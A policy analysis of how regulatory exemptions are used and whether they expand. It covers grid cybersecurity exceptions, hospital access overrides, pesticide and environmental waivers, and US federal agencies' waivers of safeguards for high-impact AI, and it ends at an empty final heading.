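### Power grid equipment that cannot comply

The North American power grid has one of the longest public records of such exemptions. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees the grid's security standards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit, writes the standards and enforces them with six regional bodies. When FERC approved eight cybersecurity standards in 2008, operators were using equipment that could not meet them but had years of useful life left. FERC therefore allowed a waiver, called a "technical feasibility exception", for equipment that cannot comply.

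NERC's *2024 Annual Report on Wide-Area Analysis of Technical Feasibility Exceptions* (2024) describes FERC's demanding conditions for an exception. An operator needs approval from its own senior managers and then from the regional body. It must propose substitute protections that provide at least comparable security, and either set a timetable for ending the exception or justify not having one. The need for the exception must be reviewed regularly. Auditors check the operator against the substitute protections instead of the original requirement, and NERC publishes totals every year.

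In 2014, 959 exceptions were in force. The number had fallen to 329 by June 2023 and was the same a year later. NERC attributes a large part of the fall to a new version of the standards. A new version changes the requirements, so the fall is not good evidence that operators fixed two-thirds of the weaknesses.

| Year to 30 June | Operators subject to the standards | With high- or medium-impact systems | With exceptions | Devices covered by exceptions |
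|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,525 | 274 | 95 | 10,859 |
| 2023 | 1,674 | 274 | 95 | 10,500 |
| 2024 | 1,725 | 270 | 94 | 11,051 |

The exceptions apply only to high- and medium-impact systems. Among operators with such systems, 35 percent hold an exception, compared with 5 percent of all operators. The number of exempt devices rose by 5 percent in the last year while the number of exceptions stayed the same, because one exception can cover hundreds of devices. In the Texas region, three operators hold five exceptions that cover 84 percent of the region's 1,970 exempt devices.

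Even these figures had to be corrected. One regional body had counted some operators twice, and another had counted four as one. NERC's tracking software at first showed only 7,787 devices for 2023 because it left out any device whose exception had an amendment pending.

The requirements from which operators most often need relief are basic ones.

| What the equipment cannot do | Exceptions in force, June 2024 |
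|---|---|
| Block or report repeated failed logins | 140 |
| Meet the rule on regular password changes | 68 |
| Keep event logs for 90 days | 52 |
| Make users prove who they are | 30 |
| Close network ports it does not need | 27 |
| Other | 12 |

About 60 percent of the exempt devices are in the class that matters most for running the grid, because their failure or misuse could affect it within 15 minutes. To compensate, operators typically isolate the devices' networks, add physical security, route logins through an intermediate computer and monitor access. These measures are sensible, since a device that cannot block password guessing is much safer if attackers cannot reach it.

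A task force of experts from NERC and the regional bodies reports that the substitutes generally provide security comparable to strict compliance, and that the exceptions have not harmed the grid's reliability. But the task force helps run the program it is judging. Years without harm are also weak evidence about the risk of a rare attack, just as the space shuttle's first 24 flights were weak evidence about the risk of a rare explosion.

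Officials almost never refuse an exception on its merits. In the year to June 2024, the regional bodies approved 78 new or amended exceptions and turned down seven, none of them because the substitute protections were weak. Three of the seven requests had the wrong number of devices, two covered devices that did not need an exception, one had gone to the wrong regional body, and an official rejected the last by accident.

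The trigger for these exceptions is much narrower than "urgent need", so approval may be less of a rubber stamp than it looks. Operators based 294 of the 329 exceptions on the ground that compliance was "not technically possible", which an engineer can check by looking at what the device can do. Only three were based on excessive cost. Operators with weak cases may well expect to be refused and not apply.

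The duration of the exceptions is more worrying, because the vast majority now have no expiry date, although FERC originally wanted a timetable for ending each one. Operators ended 44 exceptions in the year to June 2024, about 13 percent of the total. If that rate held, the average exception would last about seven and a half years. The estimate is rough, partly because NERC reports no change in the total, when 31 new exceptions and 44 terminations should have lowered it.

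### From approved exceptions to self-declared ones

The approval process is now being phased out. In 2024 NERC asked FERC to replace it with the phrase "per system capability" in the standards. An operator whose equipment cannot meet a requirement would choose its own equally effective alternative and keep the evidence for auditors. NERC argued that the burden of the existing process had come to outweigh its benefits. Operators said, for example, that they must seek approval again when they install a new door controller of a type that already has an exception, although the risk and the substitute protections are the same.

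FERC accepted most of this in March 2026. In *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), it agreed that some equipment still cannot comply and that waiting for approval can delay security improvements. The Bonneville Power Administration, which runs transmission lines in the Pacific Northwest, had also pointed out that replacing old equipment at once could stop a system from working with others. But FERC worried that nobody would know how many exceptions operators had taken, beyond those an audit happened to find. It also noted that NERC had described the duty to provide alternative protection in its filings but had not written it into the standards.

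FERC therefore ordered NERC to do the following:

- set clear criteria for using the exception, including an obligation to provide alternative protection;
- make operators report each requirement they cannot meet, the reason and the substitute;
- send FERC an annual report with anonymous totals, broken down by requirement and compared with the previous period.

FERC did not require anyone to approve an exception in advance. NERC had predicted that no technical feasibility exceptions would remain once the new standards took effect. That will be true but misleading, because a utility can keep running the same old device with the same weakness after its waiver disappears from the list. FERC's reporting requirement keeps this reclassification visible.

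NERC and MISO, which operates the grid across much of the Midwest, expect no increase in the use of exceptions. But the Edison Electric Institute, a trade association for electricity companies, told FERC that operators will "increasingly need" them as the standards require security features that equipment such as protective relays lacks. The new wording replaces the old exception in nine requirements and adds an exception to six others that had none, so total use could rise even if operators are as careful as before.

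The nine older requirements will provide a fairer test. The escape-clause theory predicts that an exemption will be used more when it is easier to invoke, and this change removes the work of getting approval while leaving the equipment much the same. If the number of self-declared exceptions from those nine requirements grows faster than new equipment can explain, that would be decent evidence of creep.

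The new standards become mandatory in 2028, although operators could adopt them voluntarily from late November 2026, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). FERC wanted the criteria ready by then, but the first annual report is not due until a year after the standards become mandatory.

### When emergency access becomes routine

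Hospitals faced the problem of self-declared exceptions much earlier. They commonly use role-based access control, in which a person's job determines which records they can open. Since 2001, Norway has also required specialist hospitals to tie access to a decision about the patient's care. But care is unpredictable, and a patient may see staff from several departments in a day. Strict rules would sometimes keep doctors from information they need immediately, so hospitals add an override.

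In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Rostad and Edsberg (2006) analysed access logs from a Norwegian hospital record system to see how staff used exceptional access. They concluded that its use was "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions". The safeguard depended on the log, but nobody could realistically audit it for misuse, such as a nurse looking up a neighbour, because it was enormous and staff had mostly given preset or uninformative reasons for access.

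The study describes a single system that relied heavily on overrides, so it does not show that their use had grown. The more informative reasons in the log pointed to needs that the hospital could have met through ordinary access rights, so frequent use does not mean that staff were snooping. Rostad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems*, suggests that the ordinary rights fitted so badly because researchers had proposed many models of access control for healthcare but had published little about what healthcare work requires. If staff on a ward need the override every day to treat their own patients, they are using it in place of an ordinary access right that the system lacks.

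Coverage loss could still be large. An override that anyone can use for any patient removes the block entirely, and privacy then depends on whether staff expect someone to check. In Sweden, all care providers must review their access logs systematically, according to *Systematic follow-ups of logs*, guidance from the privacy regulator IMY. These reviews take a lot of work. Software can reduce it by comparing each access with other hospital data to confirm that the person was treating the patient, and a Finnish trial had encouraging results. People still have to examine the remaining cases by hand.

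### Waivers that agencies reported by mistake

US civilian agencies have the opposite problem with connected devices, such as smart building controls and networked hospital equipment. Their records showed almost no exemptions, and the few listed were wrong.

The Internet of Things Cybersecurity Improvement Act of 2020 generally bars agencies from buying or using a connected device that would prevent them from meeting federal security standards. The head of an agency can waive the ban if its chief information officer determines that the waiver is necessary for national security, that the device is necessary for research, or that the agency has secured the device by other effective methods. An agency that relies on national security therefore does not have to show that it has any substitute protection. OMB's instructions require a signed memorandum, a description of the device and its purpose,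 and an end date no more than two years away.

GAO checked how 23 civilian agencies had used this power. Between June 2023 and June 2024, six of them reported a waiver, and none of the six was valid. Energy, Transportation, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported theirs because of clerical errors or a misunderstanding. The Department of Agriculture made its decision under different guidance. The Department of Health and Human Services had not described the devices, supplied a signed memorandum stating the condition for the waiver or recorded its legal authority. OMB had not checked the reported waivers, and in December 2023 it told a senator that four systems at four agencies had waivers.

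The absence of valid waivers is at least as likely to mean that agencies did not know which devices needed them as that every device met the standards. By July 2024, only three of the 23 agencies had finished the device inventories that OMB required, and one of those three, the Treasury, reported no such devices. Another agency had a single system with more than 160,000 connected devices. The Act also takes effect mainly when an information officer reviews a contract, so some older devices may not have been reviewed yet.

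Several agencies also missed the deadline for the inventories. OMB wanted them finished by the end of September 2024, and in July ten agencies told GAO they would meet that date. By the time GAO published its report in December, four of the ten said they had. Four others had moved the date to 2025, the Commerce Department had no new date, and Homeland Security gave no update. Replacing insecure equipment is much harder than completing an inventory, so remediation plans probably slip at least as often.

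Agencies are also slow to fix weaknesses that outsiders find. GAO had made 145 recommendations on the security of agencies' technology suppliers, and about 40 percent were still open in September 2024. Agencies have less freedom when attackers are already exploiting a flaw, because a binding directive from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, requires them to deal with it.

The waiver figures should now be more reliable, because GAO has closed its recommendation that OMB verify them, which means GAO considers the work done. GAO's third and last report under the Act is due in December 2026. An increase in reported waivers would be hard to read as erosion, since an agency should find some devices that need a waiver once it lists them all.

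### A deferred update in British hospitals

The WannaCry attack of May 2017 shows the harm that delaying a security fix can cause. WannaCry was malicious software that locked computers and demanded payment, and it spread through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had released an update for the flaw two months earlier. The body that ran technology for England's National Health Service sent hospitals alerts about the flaw in March and April, but many hospitals had not installed the update. The attack disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts and led to the cancellation of an estimated 19,000 appointments.

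The National Audit Office, which audits British public spending, found that every infected organisation had Windows machines that were either missing the update or too old for Microsoft's normal support. If hospitals had installed the missing update, the software could not have infected those machines in the same way.

Exemptions explain at most part of the episode. Old equipment, such as scanners running Windows XP, is the classic case for accepting a risk, but most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported. Hospitals were behind on ordinary maintenance of these machines, and the health department had no formal way of checking whether they had followed its advice. The auditors also found that better-managed firewalls would have protected hospitals whether or not they had installed the update, so a hospital with a good reason to leave a scanner alone could still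 have protected it. Because that second defence also failed, the delay in updating led to cancelled operations.

### Why some exemptions ended

Whether these exemptions ended had little to do with whether they had expiry dates. Nearly all the grid exceptions lacked one, yet operators ended 44 in a year, mostly because they replaced equipment at the end of its normal life with equipment that could comply. OMB did set a deadline for agencies to finish their inventories, but at least five of the ten agencies that had expected to meet it did not.

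Deadlines can still be useful. FERC's original timetable might have led some operators to replace equipment sooner, though nobody has compared similar devices with and without a deadline. But if a relay has another fifteen years of life and no compliant model is on the market, the regulator will probably have to keep extending the deadline until extensions become a formality.

The hospital override lasted for a different reason. Each use was over in minutes, so there was nothing to expire or renew, and no routine replacement was coming. Only a change in the ordinary access rules could have reduced the need for it. Making that change required someone to read the reasons staff gave and notice which ones recurred, but many were too vague to help.

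It is also unclear whether outside approval led to exemptions being closed. The regional grid bodies refused almost no requests on their merits. They may have helped more by keeping a list that recorded each exception's requirement, number of devices and substitute protections, so that when a utility replaced its old equipment, someone could see that the exception should end. US agencies had a two-year limit on waivers for connected devices but often lacked such a list.

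NASA told GAO that competing priorities and a tight budget had delayed its inventory. It planned to request funds to complete the work beginning in fiscal 2027, which started two years after OMB's deadline.

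## Critical-use exemptions that shrank and emergency exemptions that were renewed

On the power grid, exceptions mostly ended when operators replaced old equipment with compliant equipment. Pesticide law is a better test of whether substitutes or the design of an exemption matter more, because two of its exemptions are similar. Both mainly help farmers, normally last no more than a year, and require applicants to show that going without the chemical would be costly and that no permitted product would do the job. Yet exemptions for the fumigant methyl bromide fell almost to nothing in twenty years, while US emergency exemptions for unregistered pesticides still drew about 140 applications a year when auditors examined them in 2018.

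### Methyl bromide under the Montreal Protocol

Methyl bromide is a gas that kills pests in soil before planting, and in mills and warehouses. It also destroys ozone, so the countries in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, agreed to stop producing and importing it. Developed countries had to stop by 2005 and developing countries by 2015, except for "critical" uses. A country obtains an exemption in five steps:

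1. Growers and other users apply to their own government.
2. The government decides which uses to nominate. According to EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*, a use is critical only if losing methyl bromide would cause "a significant market disruption" and there is no feasible substitute that is acceptable for health and the environment.
3. An international committee of specialists reviews the nomination. It can recommend the full amount, recommend less, or ask for more evidence.
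4. The treaty's members approve a tonnage for each country and use, minus any stocks the country already holds.
5. The government allocates that tonnage to users.

Later requests are supposed to avoid any increase except in unforeseen circumstances, and developed countries must show that they are researching alternatives. The US conditions were also specific. For California rose nurseries, the conditions in the *List of Critical Uses* included a moderate to severe infestation of nematodes (tiny worms) and a local limit on a competing fumigant that growers had already reached.

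The following amounts, in tonnes, come mainly from the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024).

| Year | Requested | Approved | Year | Requested | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 18,700 | 16,050 | 2016 | 809 | 658 |
| 2006 | 15,610 | 13,410 | 2017 | 341 | 290 |
| 2007 | 10,670 | 9,161 | 2018 | 299 | 244 |
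| 2008 | 8,298 | 6,990 | 2019 | 147 | over 47 |
| 2009 | 6,244 | 5,255 | 2020 | 111 | 82.9 |
| 2010 | 4,044 | 3,572 | 2021 | 89.6 | 69.6 |
| 2011 | 2,928 | 2,343 | 2022 | 43.6 | 43.6 |
| 2012 | 1,460 | 1,261 | 2023 | 53.6 | 52.6 |
| 2013 | 741 | 611 | 2024 | 3.86 | 3.86 |
| 2014 | 484 | 484 | 2025 | 2.85 | 2.85 |
| 2015 | 917 | 745 | | | |

The panel's figure of 29 tonnes for 2019 must be too low, because the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, lists more than 47 tonnes for Argentina, Canada and South Africa alone. The last approved amount comes from the decision for 2025. The rise in 2015 coincides with the deadline for developing countries, which could then apply for their own exemptions.

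The treaty's members allowed the United States 37 percent of its baseline for 2005, but only 2.2 percent by 2013. The baseline is the historical amount from which the treaty measures cuts. The exemption's first year had given good reason to expect erosion, both because the allowance was so large and because in December 2005 EPA (2005) released another 611 tonnes for the year and added to the list of exempt uses.

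The last user was Canada, which needed methyl bromide to grow strawberry plants on Prince Edward Island. It received about five tonnes a year from 2011 to 2022, and less after that. In June 2025 Health Canada announced it was cancelling the use of methyl bromide on soil before planting, according to Farms.com's *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?* (2025).

The table overstates the decline in use. The panel warns that growers may have drawn on old stocks instead of switching to alternatives, and it thinks unreported stocks could amount to about 1,000 tonnes, although that could not account for a fall of 16,000 tonnes in annual approvals. The critical-use totals also leave out fumigation that stops pests from travelling with traded goods. This use falls under a separate exemption for quarantine and pre-shipment treatment, which EPA (2010) lists alongside the critical-use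 exemption.

### Emergency exemptions for unregistered pesticides

In the United States, a manufacturer must register a pesticide with the EPA separately for each use. Section 18 of the federal pesticide law lets the EPA allow an unregistered use in an emergency. A state's agriculture department usually applies for the exemption, working with growers. If the application is based on crop losses, the department must show that the losses are significant and that no registered product can control the pest. EPA staff assess the economic claim and the risks to health and the environment, and aim to decide within 50 days. If the EPA approves the use, the state supervises it and later reports how much pesticide growers applied.

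Most applications are for "specific" exemptions, which last up to a year and nearly always concern crops. Quarantine exemptions, for invasive pests, can last three years. When there is no time for the usual review, a crisis exemption allows 15 days of use.

The EPA received 1,104 applications for emergency exemptions between January 2010 and early September 2017, 1,033 of them from states, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Measures and Management Controls Needed to Improve EPA's Pesticide Emergency Exemption Process* (2018). The inspector general did not report how many the EPA granted, or how many repeated an earlier request for the same chemical on the same crop. The EPA's public database lists the chemical, site, applicant and status of each request, so a researcher could probably count the repeats.

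A state can reapply for as long as the emergency lasts, but the manufacturer is supposed to be making progress toward registering the use. If it has made no effort after three years, or five for some small-volume uses, the EPA "may deny" another exemption. In principle this is a good way to prevent endless renewals, because a repeated exemption should eventually become an ordinary, fully reviewed permission. But the EPA did not require staff to collect information on that progress, and it did not report whether exempt uses later won registration. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether repeat exemptions led to a full review or replaced it.

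The EPA sometimes refuses requests for emergency exemptions. In 2014 it turned down a request to treat as many as 3 million acres of a major field crop with a chemical that might disrupt hormones. That refusal may have prevented more exposure than dozens of refusals for small crops would have. But the public database did not include acreage, so readers could not tell whether an exemption covered a thousand acres or a million.

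EPA staff told the auditors that the number of applications had fallen, which they took as a sign of success. The inspector general replied that fewer applications did not necessarily mean less risk. The program's only official performance measure was how quickly it reviewed applications, and its operating procedures had been in draft for a decade. The EPA rejected a recommendation to measure effects on health and the environment, calling it neither appropriate nor feasible. In March 2019 the acting inspector general accepted the agency's planned corrective actions (Sheehan, 2019, *Acceptance of Planned Corrective Actions*).

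Some of the emergencies don't end. Citrus greening, a bacterial disease with no known cure, had infected about 80 percent of Florida's citrus trees by one estimate, and a 2012 study put growers' lost revenue at $1.66 billion over five years. A request justified this year will probably be justified next year too, so renewing an exemption isn't necessarily exemption creep, but it can still do serious harm. Some applicants wanted to treat citrus trees with antibiotics, which can encourage resistant bacteria. Environmental groups say the exemptions have become a way to protect growers' profits. The inspector general did not review individual decisions, so the audit doesn't show whether the groups are right.

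### Military exemptions that were seldom used

GAO's *Military Training* (2008) lists nine US environmental statutes under which the president or another authority can exempt federal facilities case by case. Six of them allow exemptions in the "paramount interest of the United States". The Congressional Research Service's *Exemptions from Environmental Law for the Department of Defense (DOD)* (2008) notes that none of the statutes has criteria for what qualifies. The Defense Department seldom asked for an exemption, but officials approved every request it made.

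A strict test therefore can't explain why the exemptions were rare. As the escape-clause theory would predict, the department's explanation was that applying was onerous, because it ran so many training exercises and had to renew most exemptions after a year or two.

In 2002 the Department of Defense asked Congress to relax six environmental laws for military activities. Congress relaxed the laws on migratory birds, marine mammals and endangered species, but repeatedly declined to relax the Clean Air Act and two laws on waste and contamination. GAO found no harm to wildlife from the bird and endangered-species changes, and found that readiness data did not confirm that environmental laws were hampering the military overall.

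The marine mammal law gave the Secretary of Defense power to grant exemptions of up to two years, and the Navy soon needed them for sonar training that may harm whales. The first exemption, in June 2006, lasted six months. The second, in January 2007, lasted two years. The longer term looks a little as if the exemptions were expanding, but the Navy at least said it would use the time to prepare a plan for complying. Environmental groups also challenged the training under other laws, and in January 2008 President Bush exempted it from the coastal protection law.

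### The surge in 2025 and 2026

Another part of the Clean Air Act lets the president grant industrial sites renewable exemptions of up to two years from limits on toxic air pollution. The technology needed to comply must be unavailable, and the exemption must serve national security. No president had used this power before 2025, according to *A Free Pass to Polluters* by NRDC, an environmental group that is suing over the exemptions. President Trump then used it in seven proclamations in one year.

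The EPA made applying easy by setting up a mailbox in March 2025 and inviting companies subject to any of nine rules to email their exemption requests by the end of the month. *Trump Exempted Some of the Nation's Biggest Polluters From Air Quality Rules* (Olalde, 2026) counted more than 180 exempt facilities by May 2026. *How Trump Gave the Worst Polluters a Free Pass* (Lipton and Joselow, 2026), a New York Times investigation, found 202 by October. NRDC says the exemptions cover a third of coal-fired power plants, nearly half of commercial sterilizers and every coke oven.

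The public could not comment before the announcements, and the EPA had not answered requests for the applicants' names when E&E News published *Trump eases industrial pollution limits*. The American Public Power Association noted that the EPA's list of 47 exemptions from the power-plant rule did not give the grounds for each one. Lipton and Joselow reviewed more than 10,000 pages of government documents and found that the pollution-control equipment was readily accessible and that companies had given little detail to support their national security claims. If they are right, many of these exemptions did not meet the legal test.

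EPA's *Clean Air Act Section 112 Presidential Exemption Information* asks companies to explain why they qualify for an exemption "while EPA reconsiders these rules". An exemption meant for plants waiting for technology thus also gave companies relief while the government rewrote the standards. Exempt power plants must still meet the older limits, so the exemptions reduce coverage less than the number of sites suggests. The power plants' exemption also covers two years from July 2027, when the new limits were due to take effect, so it has not yet excused them from any requirement.

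The Endangered Species Act has a similar history. A committee of senior officials can exempt a project from the duty to avoid endangering a species' survival, but it granted only two exemptions before 2026, in 1979 and 1992. The committee must normally find that there is no reasonable alternative and that the project's benefits outweigh those of other options. But if the Secretary of Defense finds an exemption necessary for national security, the committee "shall grant" it.

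On 31 March 2026 the committee used that clause for the first time, exempting oil and gas activities in the Gulf of Mexico. In its order, published in the Federal Register as *Endangered Species Committee* (2026), the committee concluded that the usual tests did not apply once the secretary had made the finding. On that reading, only the secretary had a real decision to make, although six officials voted. The Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee ("God Squad") Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) says the law is unclear on whether the ordinary process still applies.

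The secretary argued that environmental lawsuits threatened to halt production and so harm military readiness. A court had struck down the government's earlier analysis of the risk to wildlife, but the fisheries agency issued a new one in May 2025, in time to avoid any gap. The agency found that drilling without precautions could jeopardise the Rice's whale, of which an estimated 51 remained. The committee's order keeps the protective measures that were already part of the government's drilling program. But it covers leases issued through 2029, and activity under a lease can continue for 40 years.

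In June 2026 a federal judge also dismissed a lawsuit challenging the 2025 analysis because the exemption had made it moot (Farah, 2026, *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis*). Several groups have sued over the exemption itself.

### Substitutes, design and interests

The methyl bromide figures give some support to the view that how an exemption is designed matters. Each year from 2005 to 2013, the treaty's members approved 12 to 20 percent less than countries requested. By contrast, officials almost never refused power-grid operators or the US military on the merits. But requests for methyl bromide fell by 96 percent over the same period, so approvals would have fallen nearly as far if the members had granted every request in full. Review may have discouraged governments from making weak requests, though we can't tell from the totals how often that happened.

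Canada's experience suggests that the availability of substitutes mattered more than the procedure. Canada faced the same committee and the same duty to look for alternatives as other developed countries, yet its allowance hardly changed for more than a decade. Even a well-designed procedure that makes a country keep looking for a substitute can't guarantee that one exists.

The two pesticide exemptions also cover different kinds of need. The phase-out dealt with one chemical and a mostly shrinking list of old uses. In the stock formula, the rate of new exemptions, *g*, was close to zero after the early years, so the total would eventually approach zero as long as users gave up some exemptions each year. Section 18 has to cover new pests and newly resistant weeds, much as AI rules have to cover new uses. A steady flow of section 18 requests is therefore poor evidence of erosion. A better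 test would be how often users repeat the same request without progress toward registration, which the EPA failed to track.

Powerful interest groups probably explain why the methyl bromide exemption started so large, but they don't explain its decline unless growers found they could manage without the chemical. They explain more of the surge in Clean Air Act exemptions. The chemical industry had largely failed to persuade regulators and courts to block or delay the new rules, and then it got exemptions from a sympathetic president. The wording of the exemption had not changed, and the necessary equipment was apparently available.

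The design of the exemptions also mattered. The president could grant Clean Air Act exemptions to any number of sites without an outside expert checking whether the technology existed. A president who wanted more methyl bromide for strawberry growers would have needed other countries to approve the tonnage. Substitutes probably did most to shrink the methyl bromide exemption, but the Clean Air Act case suggests that a substitute may not end an exemption if the approver can ignore it.

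The Clean Air Act power went from no recorded use to covering 202 facilities in under two years, so long disuse is weak evidence that an exemption is safe. The power plants' exemptions run until July 2029, six months after Trump's term ends, so unless he extends them early, his successor will decide whether to renew them.

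## Critical agency operations as an exemption in US civilian AI rules

US civilian agencies may waive required AI safeguards to protect "critical agency operations", but they have hardly ever done so. The power looks as dormant as the Clean Air Act exemption did before 2025. The rarity of waivers is not reassuring, however, because the same rules give agencies several other ways to keep using a system that lacks a required safeguard, and most of these are easier to use.

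Vought (2025), director of the White House budget office (OMB), set out the rules in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum known as M-25-21. The memorandum requires agencies to put seven safeguards on "high-impact AI" by 3 April 2026 or stop using it. AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with significant effects on rights or safety, such as refusing someone a loan. The memorandum lists fifteen groups of purposes that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects and hiring federal staff.

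An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects in writing, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer people a way to appeal, and take feedback from users and the public. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the written assessment.

### The waiver, part by part

Each agency's chief AI officer may waive one or more of these safeguards for a specific system if meeting the requirement would "increase risks to safety or rights overall" or "create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

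The first ground rests on a comparison of two risks, and an outsider can at least try to check that comparison. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) describes REACH VET, a Department of Veterans Affairs program that searches health records for veterans at high risk of suicide so that clinicians can contact them. In a hypothetical case where the department had to switch the program off until a reviewer finished the paperwork, the delay might well cause more deaths than the review would prevent, and a waiver would be easy to defend.

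The second ground is much looser, because Vought defines neither "critical" nor "unacceptable". The officer must base the decision on a risk assessment of that system in its context, but Vought doesn't say how much risk an agency may accept to avoid an impediment. A busy call center could plausibly claim this ground, as could a benefits office that would fall a month behind if it stopped to test its fraud-detection program.

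The procedure for granting a waiver is stricter than the conditions that allow one. The officer cannot delegate the decision, must put it in writing, and must report its scope, justification and evidence to OMB within 30 days. The officer must also certify each year that the waiver is still valid, and the agency must publish a summary of each waiver. Even when an agency keeps a system out of its public inventory, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires it to publish the number of safeguards it has waived for that system.

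A waiver has no expiry date, and the agency does not have to provide a compensating safeguard. The yearly certification is a kind of renewal, but the person who granted the waiver also certifies it. OMB receives a report but does not have to approve or reject anything.

OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), which responds to public comments on an earlier draft, acknowledges complaints that chief AI officers would have too much discretion. Some commenters wanted time limits on waivers, and others wanted no waivers at all. OMB instead added the yearly certification and the public summaries.

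### What changed between 2024 and 2025

The current waiver standard uses the same test, word for word, as the Biden administration's memorandum M-24-10, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The texts therefore do not support Langevin's claim that the current standard is broader and more permissive than the one it replaced. The important changes were to the other ways agencies can be exempted from the rules.

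In 2024 the main exemption was an extension of up to a year, which an agency could request from OMB if it could not meet the original deadline of 1 December 2024. OMB said it would not renew these extensions. The CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024) shows that agencies had reported 227 uses of AI that could affect rights or safety by mid-December, and that 206 of them, or 91 percent, had received extensions. Martorana (2025), writing in *AI in Action* as federal chief information officer, said OMB had granted extensions "in select cases", a phrase that suggests a much smaller share.

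OMB considered, among other things, whether refusing an extension would interrupt "critical government processes". Agencies were therefore already citing critical operations, but they did so to get more time and had little need for waivers. Systems with extensions could still have safeguards. Martorana reported that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80 percent of these uses and independent evaluations for more than 70 percent.

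The extensions should have run out by December 2025. Before then, Vought's memorandum replaced the old one and gave every agency until April 2026, so systems that had already received a final extension got about four more months without agencies having to request them.

Vought dropped the extension procedure but made two other exits easier. Under the 2024 memorandum, only the chief AI officer could find that a system in a presumed category was not really covered. The officer needed a documented risk assessment and had to report the finding to OMB within 30 days. Now "an appropriate agency official" can make the finding and notify the chief AI officer in writing. The chief AI officer can overrule it, but has to send it to OMB only on request. (A table at the end of the memorandum does list these findings among the things agencies must report to OMB, so the text is not consistent.)

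The other change from the 2024 memorandum was a general exemption for pilots. A pilot must be limited in scale and duration, but Vought sets no maximum for either. People must be able to opt out where possible, and the agency must apply the safeguards "where practicable".

| Way out under the 2025 memorandum | Who decides | What that person must show | How OMB learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver | The chief AI officer, in person | A written risk assessment supporting one of the two grounds | A report within 30 days |
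| Pilot | The chief AI officer | That the trial is limited in scale and duration | The annual inventory |
| Finding that a system is not high-impact | "An appropriate agency official" | Written reasons | The annual inventory, or on request |
| Exclusion of intelligence agencies | Nobody | Nothing | It does not |

National security systems, which follow separate rules, are outside the memorandum altogether.

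Publication also became weaker. In *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024), OMB told agencies to publish a full list of their findings that systems were not covered. Vought still requires a public summary of each finding, but OMB's 2025 reporting instructions cover how to publish waivers and have no matching section for these findings. In the inventories, the findings appear as a label, sometimes with a brief reason.

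### The deadline of 3 April 2026

Agencies had prepared for waivers but did not seem to expect to grant them. In autumn 2025, the news site FedScoop reviewed about 20 agencies' plans for complying with the memorandum. *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* reported that all but three discussed waivers and that no agency said it had approved one. Four agencies, including Labor and Veterans Affairs, said none of their systems needed one. The National Archives planned to allow waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

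After the deadline, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and compared their answers with their inventories. It reported the results below in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

| Agency | What it did about high-impact AI |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Answered the safeguard questions for 90 deployed uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
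| Labor | Listed one use; said it had paused or discontinued anything that fell short |
| NASA | Said its one use had proper safeguards, but listed the monitoring plan as unfinished and the independent review as incomplete |
| State | Retired one pilot; listed no appeal process for its other two uses |
| EPA | Reclassified a records system; had not met all the requirements for its one deployed use |
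| Energy | Reclassified two deployed uses |
| General Services Administration | Published an inventory without risk ratings |
| Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | Published no updated inventory |

The only waiver FedScoop described was at the Energy Department, where the chief AI officer waived the independent review of a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that searched documents for lessons from past work. But the department had rated the tool as not high-impact, so it did not need a waiver. This resembles the waivers for connected devices that agencies reported to OMB by mistake, though the department may also have been overly cautious.

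Veterans Affairs provides the best evidence that the rule had some force. GovExec (2026) reported that the department had 215 of the government's 445 high-impact uses, far more than any other agency. The department claimed no waivers and withdrew four systems that it could have tried to keep. However, its answers about its safeguards don't prove that they work, and nobody outside the department has checked.

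The EPA's position is harder to reconcile with the memorandum. After 3 April, an agency with a deployed high-impact system had to have the safeguards in place, waive them or switch the system off. The EPA had a deployed system that did not yet meet all the requirements, and it told FedScoop that it was still confirming the status of its AI. FedScoop reported no waiver. This looks like non-compliance, which takes an agency even less effort than an exemption if there are no consequences. When OMB took comments on its first draft rules in late 2023, some commenters asked it to tie agencies' budgets to compliance, but it declined to commit to that.

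Two of the departments without updated inventories, Justice and Homeland Security, account for 169 of the 445 high-impact uses, or 38 percent, according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an outside site that republishes OMB's data. Homeland Security's uses include Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to identify people from photographs. The department had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, but it had known the deadline for a year.

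OMB's combined inventory for 2025, published later in April, settled little. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Timing may explain part of that gap, since Veterans Affairs added its answers only around the deadline. In the version that AI Analytics published in August, 16 of the 445 high-impact uses had an established appeal process and 78 had one in progress. Agencies had marked 34 as not applicable and left the question blank for the other 317. Many of those blanks are legitimate because agencies have to answer only for fully deployed systems. But that also means a high-impact pilot can run without the full safeguards and without any public account of which ones it has.

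### Reclassification in place of waivers

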